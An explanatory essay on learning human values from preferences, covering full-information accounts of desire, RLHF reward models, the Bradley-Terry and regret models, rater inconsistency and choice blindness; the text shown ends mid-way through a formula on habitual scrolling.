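# Learning Human Values from Preferences, and Correcting Desires by Full Information

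## What it means to learn what people want

Preference learning is a field of artificial intelligence research that uses what people say and choose to estimate what they want. Companies use it to train chatbots, select social media posts and recommend films. People often choose without knowing the relevant facts, an old problem in philosophy that also affects preference learning. For example, a thirsty person might reach for a glass of bleach, believing it is water. They have chosen the glass and would point to it if asked what they wanted, but nobody who knew what was in it would say they want to drink bleach.

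The bleach example comes from a post on the forum LessWrong that crazy88 co-wrote, about what makes something valuable to a person. The post considers the answer "whatever the person would desire with full information", because the bleach is a counterexample to the more obvious answer, "whatever the person desires". In a comment on the post, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky turned the example into an engineering problem. An accurate model of this person will predict that they drink the bleach, but we would want an AI to give them water.

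A human helper has little trouble here. The helper takes the glass away, fetches water and expects thanks. People often make similar corrections in smaller matters. *Normative extrapolated volition*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, describes a friend who asks for orange juice from the refrigerator. There is none, but there is lemonade, and you bring that because you suppose your friend would want it on seeing what you see. You are guessing at a second choice, and a friend who would rather have nothing can send it back. Taking a glass out of someone's hand is bolder. It is justified because the helper is confident about two things that the reaching does not show: what is in the glass and what the person wanted.

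The standard technique for a program that sees only the person reaching for the glass is inverse reinforcement learning. The program looks for a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, under which the observed behavior would make sense. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) points out that this technique assumes the person acts at least roughly in the best way available. If the program's records list the glass as bleach, it will therefore score bleach above staying thirsty. If they list only a clear liquid in a glass, it will score clear liquids in glasses highly, which is closer to the truth but no safer. The calculation is sound in both cases, but it has no term for what the person believes.

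Better prediction would not expose the fault either, since both reward functions correctly predict that the next person with the same mistaken belief will reach for the glass. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, make this point with someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict every cigarette and still miss what the smoker values. They also show that what a choice reveals about someone's preferences depends on what that person believed. For example, when someone takes a roundabout route through a neighborhood where the noodle shop has closed, the route is evidence of a taste for noodles if the walker believed the shop was open, but not otherwise.

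### Preferences, desires and beliefs

"What a person wants" can mean several different things, and the bleach example shows how they differ. A *stated preference* is what a person reports preferring when asked. A *revealed preference* is one that an observer attributes to a person because it would explain the person's choices. Economists attribute these preferences by a simple rule, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences: if a person picks option X from a set that also contains option Y, then X counts as at least as good as Y for that person. By that rule, the drinker ranks drinking the bleach at least as high as leaving it on the table.

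Asking people what they want can work better than watching them, depending on the question. Someone who reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water, will answer "this glass" if asked "this glass or nothing?" but "water" if asked "bleach or water?" The person asking must already know which question matters. There is also some dispute about whether to treat an answer as another piece of behavior, like reaching for the glass, or as a report by someone with privileged access to their own mind.

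Hausman (2000) argues in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* that the notion of revealed preference is so unclear that economists should give it up. The main objection is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, so we can't infer preferences from choices alone. Berneman illustrates this with an investor in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*. To explain why she buys one stock rather than another, we need to know both that she likes larger returns and which stock she expects to return more. Given suitable beliefs, any set of choices is consistent with any set of preferences.

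Hausman allows that choices reveal preferences once we know the person's beliefs. Berneman thinks even this is too strong. The investor may want larger returns, believe that a soybean fund will deliver them, and still buy the other fund because of a slip or a last-moment emotion. An observer who knew her beliefs would then wrongly conclude that she prefers lower returns. So a choice depends on at least what a person wants, what she believes, and what happens between deciding and acting. Some economists reply that they study patterns of choice and don't need mental states. That may be enough for forecasting a market, but not for helping someone whose beliefs are wrong.

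An *actual desire* is what a person wants now, with present beliefs, whether or not the person reports it or acts on it. The drinker has more than one, including the desire to drink from this glass and the desire for water or for relief from thirst. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire distinguishes an *intrinsic desire*, which is wanting something for its own sake, from an *instrumental desire*, which is wanting it as a means to something else. A person can want something in both ways, as a father does who wants his child to flourish for the child's sake and also because he would otherwise lose sleep. Instrumental desires arise by reasoning. Someone who wants relief from thirst, and believes that drinking from this glass would bring it, comes to want to drink from this glass, and wants it more strongly the more useful it seems. If they stop believing this, they lose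 the instrumental desire but still want relief from thirst.

The philosopher Bernard Williams used an earlier example similar to the bleach case in the essay *Internal and external reasons*. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle of petrol contains gin. In one sense he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, because his desire and his belief would explain his doing so. Williams nevertheless concludes that he has no reason, because a desire gives a person no reason to act if it depends on a false belief, or if the person is wrong that the act would serve it. Both conditions apply here, to different desires. The man's desire to drink what is in the bottle depends on his false belief that it is gin. His desire for gin does not, but he is wrong that drinking from this bottle would satisfy it.

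Williams adds that the man acts rationally given his false belief. This is awkward for preference learning, because a program that searched his conduct for bad reasoning would find none.

An *informed desire* is what a person would want if they had the relevant facts and made no errors of reasoning. The thirsty person's informed desire is for water from another glass. This case is unusually simple because the person lacks only one fact, and learning it wouldn't change their goals. The smoker may already have all the facts and lack only self-control. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe a viewer who is still finding out which films they like and tries several genres before settling on thrillers. That viewer doesn't yet know their own taste, and nobody else can tell them what it is.

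### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude mostly learn what people want by asking them to compare answers, rather than by watching what they reach for, because much of what a chatbot does has no answer key. In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of a textbook on the method, Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots, and asks which is better. Nobody can look that up the way they could look up who is president, so developers use human judgment as the signal.

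The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and it has three steps:

1. Comparisons. A rater sees a request with two answers to it and marks the better answer. Many raters do this many times over.
2. Reward model. The developers fit a second program, which takes in a piece of text and returns a number, so that the answers raters picked tend to score higher than the answers they passed over. A statistical formula converts the wins and losses into scores.
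3. Training. The developers adjust the chatbot by trial and error until it produces answers that the reward model scores highly.

The computation requires no claim about what people want, because the data only record which answer someone clicked. Developers make that claim between the first and second steps, when they take the click as evidence of a preference and the fitted number as a measure of it. In the third step they go further and treat a higher number as a better answer. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, list these commitments among the method's assumptions: that human preferences exist, that all of them can be quantified and measured, and that raising the score improves the behavior. They keep the name "reward model" because it describes a target for training without implying that the model accurately represents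 human values.

False beliefs, like the one in the bleach example, can affect the first step, when raters compare answers. Suppose a rater wants sound advice about a medicine but picks the better-written of two answers, unaware that it gives the wrong dose. The reward model then learns to score answers with similar features somewhat higher, and the chatbot is trained to raise its score. Lambert also mentions problems that don't depend on false beliefs. Raters' preferences shift as they work through a long series of examples, but the model treats each judgment as independent of the last. It also combines several different kinds of considerations into a single number.

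A rater's click is a stated preference, as defined above, because the rater is answering a question. Writers on AI often call it a revealed preference, treating the answer like any other behavior. Which label they use matters less than the step that usually follows, from calling it a "preference" to calling it a "value".

### How alignment research uses the word "values"

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined how often researchers take that step. Alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act according to human intentions or values. The team started with four much-cited papers, gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, sorted these by citation count, and kept 94 that treat values as a central concern. Two team members answered thirteen questions about each paper. They found that 79% of the papers neither define nor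 describe what they mean by values, and that 82% use preferences as a proxy for them. Only 9% start from principles. About 90% treat values as measurable, and 53% treat them as static.

The 79% figure is less reliable than the 82%. Two of the team's readers agreed about 86% of the time on whether a paper deals in preferences or principles, but only 75% of the time on whether it defines value. Cohen's kappa, a measure where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement, averaged just 0.22 for the question about definitions. The 82% figure has a sampling problem. Three of the four starting papers have "human feedback" or "human preferences" in their titles, so papers that cite them were likely to lean toward preferences. The result describes RLHF and closely related work well, but it is weaker evidence about alignment research as a whole, and the sample stops at 2024.

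Within those limits the habit is real, and it persists in newer methods such as direct preference optimization, which has no separate reward model but still learns from the same kind of comparisons. Some researchers also defend saying nothing about values. Smart and colleagues quote Jan Leike and colleagues, who wrote in 2018 that their approach is "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", provided that people supply enough feedback. They have a point, since a developer doesn't need a theory of value to stop a chatbot from insulting its users. But more feedback would not correct the thirsty person's mistake, because a thousand more people with the same false belief would choose the same glass. Long Ouyang and colleagues were more careful in the 2022 paper that applied RLHF to GPT-3. They wrote that their procedure fits the system to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", which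 they did not equate with human values.

### Three questions

Even with unlimited comparisons or choices, and a correct account of how people make them, learning may leave some facts about what people want unsettled. For example, someone who reaches for a glass of bleach may like bleach, or may like water and falsely believe the glass contains it. Watching them reach for it again won't show which is true, but a different kind of evidence might, such as asking them what is in the glass.

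Whether desires need correcting by information at all is a separate question. Philosophers who think they do hold some form of full-information account, on which a person's good is what that person would want, or advise, if fully informed. The bleach case supports them less than it seems to, because the person already wants water, and a skeptic can say that only the belief needs correcting. A harder test needs facts that would change the person's end itself. LessWrong's page gives the example of someone set on revenge against the Capulet family who would give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. Williams thought that imagination could have a similar effect, since a person who gets a concrete sense of what a project would involve may stop wanting it. Unlike the bleach case, these examples raise the question of whether a helper has more reason to act on the later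 desire than on the earlier one.

If correction is called for, a program might be able to learn how to do it, or somebody might have to specify it. In the comment under crazy88's post, Yudkowsky suggests separating the person's ends from their beliefs inside the model, replacing those beliefs with the AI's more accurate ones, and running the decision again. This works for the glass because everyone agrees on which belief is wrong. In the revenge case, it leaves open which arguments the person hears, in what order, and for how long. According to LessWrong's page, the things able to change a mind might include images that in effect hack the brain, so the procedure needs some rule for telling valid arguments from those that merely persuade. People may have views about that rule, and a program could perhaps learn it by asking them. Or the rule may be a normative specification, a standard for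 which wants count and which corrections are allowed, that somebody has to choose because the data do not contain it.

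## What a reward model recovers from comparisons

The statistical formula that turns raters' picks into scores is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a reward, which is a single number, and that a rater's chance of choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

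chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = reward of A − reward of B

This is the logistic function. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Under this model, someone who prefers A will sometimes pick B by mistake, and will do so more often when the gap is small.

### Fitting the rewards

Suppose raters compare two answers, A and B, to the same question 100 times and pick A 75 times. The fitting program finds the rewards that make those picks as likely as possible by minimizing a loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the answer the rater picked. If the two rewards are equal, the loss is 0.69. If A's reward is 3 higher, the loss is 0.80, because the model gives only a 5% chance to each of the 25 picks for B. The loss is lowest, at 0.56, when A's reward is about 1.1 higher, which gives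 A a 75% chance.

If a third answer, C, loses to B 75 times in 100, B's reward is 1.1 above C's, which puts A's reward 2.2 above C's. The model then predicts that raters would pick A over C 90% of the time, although nobody has compared the two. If raters actually picked A over C only 60% of the time, no three rewards would fit all the data. In a chatbot's reward model, a neural network computes each reward from the text, so the model can also make predictions for answers that no rater has seen.

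### What unlimited data would leave open

Rewards of 1.1, 0 and −1.1 fit this example, and so do 101.1, 100 and 98.9, because the formula uses only the differences between rewards. Raters normally compare answers to the same prompt (the user's request), so each prompt has its own arbitrary zero point. An answer about taxes that scores 3 therefore isn't necessarily better than a poem that scores 1.

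Comparisons also do not determine the scale of the rewards unless the developers know how error-prone the raters are. A 75% win rate for option A could come from careful raters who slightly prefer it or careless raters who strongly prefer it. More comparisons would not distinguish these cases, because the win rate depends only on the strength of the preference multiplied by the raters' consistency.

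A rater who never made mistakes would reveal less than one whose errors follow the Bradley-Terry model. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that error-free comparisons show only the order of the options, while Bradley-Terry errors also show how far apart they are. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example. A program can play safe and get 0, or take a gamble with even odds of winning some amount or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the win is worth more than 10. But a rater who never errs will rank winning above playing safe, and playing safe above losing, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. To learn from this rater whether the program should gamble, the developers would have to ask about the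 gamble itself.

Researchers also use comparisons to train robots and game-playing programs. A rater watches two clips of behavior and picks the better one, and the model gives a reward to each step in a clip. Skalse and colleagues worked out which reward functions would fit unlimited comparisons, assuming that the discount rate (how much less later rewards count) and the error rate are known. If raters compare clips of every length, even a single step against no steps, the comparisons determine the reward of every step that can occur. If raters compare only complete runs, more reward functions fit. For example, a reward function could add 5 points whenever a robot enters the kitchen and subtract 5 whenever it leaves. The totals stay the same for runs that start and end outside the kitchen, though the two amounts need adjusting if later rewards count for less. Steps that no run can reach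 could have any reward.

Much of this has no effect on behavior. The zero point for a prompt doesn't change which answer to that prompt is best, and the kitchen bonus doesn't change the robot's best route. The scale matters a little more, because developers usually train a chatbot to maximize its reward minus a penalty for drifting from its original behavior. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving that penalty.

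The zero point does matter when a task can vary in length. Knox and colleagues describe a program that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, so it does best by getting there quickly. Adding 2 to every reward leaves all comparisons between clips of equal length unchanged, but the program now gains 1 point per step and does best by never reaching the goal. In experiments, Knox and colleagues found that summed rewards did catastrophically badly on such tasks until they extended each clip past the end of the task with steps worth 0.

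A new environment can also expose rewards that the data didn't determine. If a robot can reach places that were out of reach during training, its rewards there depend on what the learning program happened to assign without data. Learning from demonstrations, as inverse reinforcement learning does, can determine an action's average reward over its possible outcomes, but not the reward of each outcome. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the new environment changes the odds of those outcomes for enough actions, the learned rewards can favor almost any behavior.

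### Summed reward or regret

Researchers disagree about how raters choose between two clips. The standard assumption is that raters favor the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox and colleagues argue that raters instead judge each clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behavior.

Suppose a van loses 1 point per step until it reaches its destination. In the first clip it takes two steps toward the destination, and in the second it takes two steps away. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so the standard assumption predicts that raters will split evenly. But in the second clip the van has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back to where it started. That clip has a regret of 4 and the first has a regret of 0, so the regret model predicts that 98% of raters will pick the first.

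The regret of a step is the total reward the van could expect if it acted as well as possible from its current position, minus the total it could expect if it took this step and then acted as well as possible. The regret of a clip is the sum over its steps. The two models make the same predictions when each action has only one possible outcome and both clips start in the same place and run to the end of the task. They differ when clips stop partway through the task or when luck affects the outcome. For example, a winning lottery ticket adds to the summed reward, but buying it still adds to the regret if the ticket was a bad bet.

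Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons made by regret are enough to recover the best behavior. Regret is never below zero, and it is zero only if every step in the clip was one of the best available. Clips with zero regret therefore rank highest, and together they contain every best action in every situation. Any reward function that reproduces the raters' picks must rank the same clips highest, so it recommends the same actions. The proof holds even if raters make errors, provided they pick the clip with lower regret more than half the time. Comparisons made by summed reward have no such guarantee. They can fail to recover the best behavior when raters make no errors, as in the gamble, or when tasks vary in length. They can also fail with one-step clips, which carry no information about how much later rewards should count.

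The proof assumes that people answer by regret, so Knox and colleagues also tested whether they do. They taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid, earning $50 at its destination and losing $50 if it hits a sheep. The workers compared pairs of three-step clips. After removing people who seemed not to understand the game, the team had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted these with a loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. The difference is real but not large. The regret model gave the clip that people picked an average probability (geometric mean) of about 57%, compared with about 54% for the summed-reward model.

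The difference in the van's eventual behavior was smaller still. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always led to nearly the best possible driving, and with between 18 and 90, the regret model did so more often. The team had collected some of the data to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random driving without that data. The experiment used a single simple game whose rewards the researchers had chosen. This let them check the answers, but it is weak evidence of how people judge things they care about themselves.

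*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains why assuming summed reward works so well even if people don't answer that way. When developers assume summed reward but raters answer by regret, the fitted numbers measure how much worse each action is than the best one available. The best action in any situation scores 0 and the others score less, so a program that treats these numbers as rewards still picks the best actions. Real fits contain errors, though, and if an error lets the program gain a fraction of a point each time it goes around in a circle, it will never finish its task.

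Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that the regret model requires raters to know what the best behavior is. Suppose a rater wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge of a grid will reappear on the right, next to some treasure. The rater picks the clip in which it moves left. A program built on the assumption that the rater knows the grid will assign a high reward to the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy propose scoring each clip by the sum of its rewards plus the rater's own estimate, right or wrong, of the reward that will follow. The program learns that estimate separately. They proved that this recovers the rater's goals if the rater's preferences fit some reward function and the rater judges every clip by a single, consistent picture of the future. In chess, for example, the program could learn that a rater who likes clips in which the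 opponent loses a queen only wants to win. That would separate an instrumental desire from an intrinsic one, but a rater's mistake about what happens during the clip itself would still end up in the learned reward.

The answer also depends on how researchers put the question. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, found that they could bring people's answers close to either summed reward or regret by training people or by showing them the relevant quantity for each clip. Rewording the question also worked, but only in some settings. When the team trained people on one task and tested them on another, the training failed to carry over for one of the preference models, perhaps because it tired people out. So researchers can partly choose what a comparison means when they design the interface, and it may have no fixed meaning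 for them to discover.

The dispute has mattered little for chatbots so far because raters mostly compare single replies, and for these both models lead to the same calculation. The calculations would differ if raters compared longer conversations. Researchers haven't settled on either model. *SP3O* (2026) proposes one between the two, in which raters extrapolate from what they see in the clip but don't need to know the best behavior.

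### Raters who disagree

All of this assumes that the raters share one set of rewards. Developers usually pool comparisons from many anonymous people, and pooling can hide what any of them wants. Suppose 60% of raters favor A by 2 units and 40% favor B by 4. Raters in the larger group pick A 88% of the time, and those in the smaller group pick it 2% of the time. Overall, A wins about 54% of comparisons (0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.02), so the fitted reward gap is 0.14 in A's favor. No rater has that preference, and the average preference favors B by 0.4 (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4).

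This happens because the logistic function flattens. Once someone picks B 98% of the time, a stronger preference can barely raise that rate. If the minority favored B by 8 units instead of 4, A's share would fall by less than one percentage point, while the average preference would move from −0.4 to −2. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, explain that pooled fitting produces a Borda ranking, which orders answers by how often they beat the alternatives rather than by how much people like them on average. More comparisons would not help if each rater answers only once, because a population in which everyone favors A by 0.14 would also choose it 54% of the time.

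Echenique and colleagues show that response times can. They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a rater's leaning starts at zero and wanders randomly while drifting toward the preferred answer. The stronger the preference, the faster the drift. When the leaning has moved a set distance in either direction, the rater picks the answer on that side. If you ignore the time this takes, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. If you record it, strong preferences show up as quick answers. With the set distance at one half, which matches the reward units used here, the model gives these figures:

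| Raters | Preference for A | Chance of picking A | Average time (model units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 60% who favor A | +2 | 88% | 0.19 |
| The 40% who favor B | −4 | 2% | 0.12 |
| Everyone mildly favors A | +0.14 | 54% | 0.25 |

Echenique and colleagues recover the average by counting each pick as +1 for A or −1 for B and multiplying it by a weight, which is large for quick answers and close to zero for slow ones. They proved that, with the right weights, the average of these products approaches the true average preference, here −0.4, as the data grow. Each rater needs to answer only once, and nobody has to track who answered what. The researchers also estimate the set distance from the response times, relying mainly on the quickest.

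The main assumption is that every rater has the same set distance, and so is equally cautious. If caution varies, the estimated distance shifts toward that of the least cautious raters. Someone who clicks quickly out of boredom will look like someone with a strong preference. Reading time is another difficulty, since long answers take longer to compare whatever the rater thinks of them. The method can subtract a fixed delay, and Echenique and colleagues suggest adding answer length to the model as a feature. They leave delays that vary randomly between raters to future work.

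In simulations, the usual method's error stopped shrinking as the data grew, while the new method's error kept falling. Echenique and colleagues also tested both methods on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. They compared each method's estimate with the average of separate fits for each person, using a score where 1 means that the estimate weighs money against delay in the same proportion as that average. The new method scored about 0.998 and the usual one about 0.994, a small gain on a task where the usual method already did well. The new method has not been tested on the long, varied answers that chatbot raters read, because standard datasets for training chatbots don't record response times.

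### Informed, consistent and correctly modeled raters

In the best case, a reward model learns from one rater, or several who agree. The rater knows everything relevant about the answers, has the same preferences every day, and makes errors exactly as Bradley-Terry assumes, at a known rate. With unlimited comparisons, the model can then recover the order of the answers to every prompt and the size of every gap between them. This is enough to find the best answer and, because the gaps are known, to choose between a dependable answer and one that might turn out either excellent or useless. The rater doesn't need to know or explain what makes an answer good.

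Weaker conditions often suffice in practice. The van in Knox and colleagues' game drove almost perfectly after about 180 preferences from people whose answers didn't quite match either model. But the game had a known goal, and the researchers had explained the rewards to everyone before asking for comparisons.

Each condition prevents a different failure. If a rater's answers change with the wording or the day, there may be no single set of rewards to find. If the rater's errors follow some other rule, the fitted gaps can be the wrong size or even have the wrong sign. False beliefs, like the one in the bleach example, are harder to notice because a reward model can fit mistaken choices perfectly.

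## What people say they want and what they choose

Raters' answers change with the wording and the day. The Bradley-Terry model treats these changes as errors around a real preference, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some answers reflect no preference at all. They start from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political question twice, months apart, many gave answers that were no more consistent than random ones. People answer even when they have no opinion, either to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the results change a lot when a survey lets them say "I don't know".

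### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues divide raters' answers into four kinds. Their examples come from PRISM, a public dataset in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries scored chatbot replies from 1 to 100.

- A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no preference but has to respond. One rater scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
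- A *constructed preference* is one that the rater puts together on the spot from whatever comes to mind. One rater gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced at one time and evasive at the other.
- A *measurement artifact* comes from a fault in the task or in how the rater carried it out. A chatbot that merely repeated the user's prompt got 47 and 1 from the same rater, who had probably not read carefully the time it got 47.
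- A *genuine preference* is a real attitude. It tends to stay the same over time and across wordings, and to predict what the person does, though it may still be unsettled.

They would leave out or discount non-attitudes, ask better questions where raters construct their preferences, repair faulty tasks, and train on the genuine preferences.

To find out how common inconsistency is, the team used a program that measures how close two texts are in meaning to find pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had scored. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 20% of 683 pairs were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, 36% of 673 pairs were inconsistent.

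The PluriHarms figure is probably too high. All 673 cases involve the same seven pairs of requests, and the team judged that in four pairs one request was more harmful than the other, so raters were right to score them differently. For the three pairs in which both requests meant the same thing, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

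Forty-four of the inconsistent pairs in PRISM were exact repeats, in which a person scored the same reply to the same prompt twice. The team classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These counts cover only inconsistent answers. They also depend on the team's view of what people can have preferences about. For example, the team classified "Hello" as a non-attitude because it thinks a greeting gives raters nothing to prefer.

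Pooling many inconsistent answers would cancel their errors if they erred equally in both directions, but in PluriHarms the less consistent half of the raters scored requests 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. The scale may explain part of this, because someone who scores everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent and so will look both strict and reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

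### Choice blindness

People can also fail to recognize their own choices. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, people chose between photographs of faces, and the experimenters then secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many explained in detail why they had preferred a face they had turned down. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*.

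In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the same trick on people comparing chatbot answers. Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs. After half of the comparisons, a new page showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. Four times per participant, the page showed the answer they had rejected. Participants missed 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant had picked an answer that used the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the "morning star". The page then showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

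Each swap came after the rater's click, so the 91% doesn't measure errors in the clicks. It may also overstate how many people were fooled. Participants saw the answer with nothing to compare it to, and Wu counted a swap as noticed only if they said so in their written reason, which paid workers may have been reluctant to do. 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and some gave reasons that fitted the answer they had originally picked. The result casts more doubt on raters' explanations than on their clicks. Asking raters to explain their choices is a common safeguard, but a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the rater had that reason, or even made that choice.

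Wu also tested how much mislabeling a reward model can tolerate by flipping randomly chosen labels in a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons. Wu measured the margin, which is the average reward gap between the better and worse answers in a separate test set. Flipping about 16% of the labels halved the margin for a small model, and flipping about 33% halved it for a larger one. Developers usually check accuracy instead, which is the share of test pairs in which the model scores the better answer higher. Flipping 10% of the labels reduced the small model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

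Random errors in preference labels can shrink the reward gap between two answers without changing the result of an accuracy check. Suppose raters pick A over B 88% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2 under the Bradley-Terry formula. If 10% of the labels flip at random, A wins 80% of the time (0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.1) and the fitted gap falls to 1.4. If 30% flip, A wins 65% of the time and the gap falls to 0.6. A still scores higher than B in both cases, so the accuracy check gives the same result, but the fitted gap understates how much better A is. The size of the gap matters when an answer could turn out well or badly.

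Flips did more harm when Wu concentrated them on close calls. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins changed the small model's verdict on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu flipped the 30% with the largest. Real raters also waver most on close calls, but this test exaggerates the effect because Wu reversed every close pair, while a wavering rater would still label about half of them correctly.

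### What variable answers can still show

A person who picks A over B 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, which is what the Bradley-Terry model measures. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this, but they worry that the same 75% could come from someone who has no preference and picks whichever answer appears first, if A appeared first three times out of four. Developers can rule out that explanation by shuffling the order of the answers, if they think to do so, but wording is harder to vary in this way.

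Answers are also steadier when one option is clearly better. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people, over three to five sessions, which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Six of the decisions came up twice in every session. People changed their answers between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the decision. They were steadiest when seven of the eight facts about the patients favored the same one, and less steady when the facts were evenly divided.

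*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a similar test with chatbot answers. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same answer 74% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 59% if they had called it slightly better. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance.

People may sometimes change their answers for the better. In the kidney study, some participants relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them or become tired. Keswani and colleagues note that choices alone cannot show which, and they ask whether a system should follow the earlier preference, the later one or neither.

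Asking people to describe what they want in general doesn't avoid these problems. For *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) read the 1,500 descriptions PRISM participants wrote of how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some people meant sourced claims, some meant expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views included. Many also distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do if asked, which nobody can express by picking one of two answers.

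*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what 1,396 people said mattered to them with the scores they then gave chatbots' replies. People who cared more than others about a quality, such as creativity, gave higher scores to chatbots that other participants found strong on that quality. But they did not give higher scores to replies that did better on a direct measure of it, such as variety of vocabulary. Specific requests were more informative. People who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their scores, even if they had made the request in an earlier conversation. So even a sincere general statement may not help a developer much in predicting which reply a person will like.

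### Why choices seemed to be better evidence

Economists have traditionally trusted choices over statements, partly because choosing means giving something up. Anyone can say they value fresh vegetables, but buying them leaves less money for other things. Choosing also doesn't require people to put their preferences into words. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveler who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover, which the traveler hadn't thought to rule out.

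Ellis and Huang compared how well people's choices and their written instructions predict what they will choose next. They had 267 people choose between lotteries 13 times and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose lotteries for them. One copy of the chatbot Claude received a person's choices, another received the instructions, and each predicted the person's next 13 choices. The copy with the choices was right 74% of the time and the copy with the instructions 71%. Two past choices were enough to match the accuracy of the written instructions. The instructions seem to have done worse because of how people wrote them, since instructions that an AI wrote in their place worked about as well as the choices. When participants had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, they picked the better one about as often as they would have by chance.

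The test favors choices because it counts a prediction as correct when it matches what the person chose next. Choices had the largest advantage among people who often broke the standard rules for choosing under risk, for example by switching from the safer lottery to the riskier one when both chances of winning shrank by the same factor. Some of these people may consider the switch a mistake, but an agent that copied it would still score well on this test.

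### Habit, temptation and addiction

Repeated choices normally count as strong evidence of a preference, but people also repeat choices out of habit or addiction. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) object that revealed preferences mix what people value with impulse, addiction and social pressure, with no way to separate them. A person who puts work before relationships makes the same choices whether they are ambitious or doing what others expect.

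Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips without noticing. The host could refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. They built a mathematical model of the same problem on social media, in which each user has two sides. System 1 is impulsive, and if an item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next item automatically. If the item doesn't, system 2 decides whether to stay by considering what the rest of the session is likely to be worth. The model uses four quantities:

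- *v* is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of spending the same time on something else.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item appeals to system 1, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its "moreishness".

A session has two phases. While system 2 is still interested, the user gains v − W per item, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. Once system 2 has had enough, the user keeps scrolling for as long as each item appeals to system 1. That phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs the user W. Adding the phases together gives:

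average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

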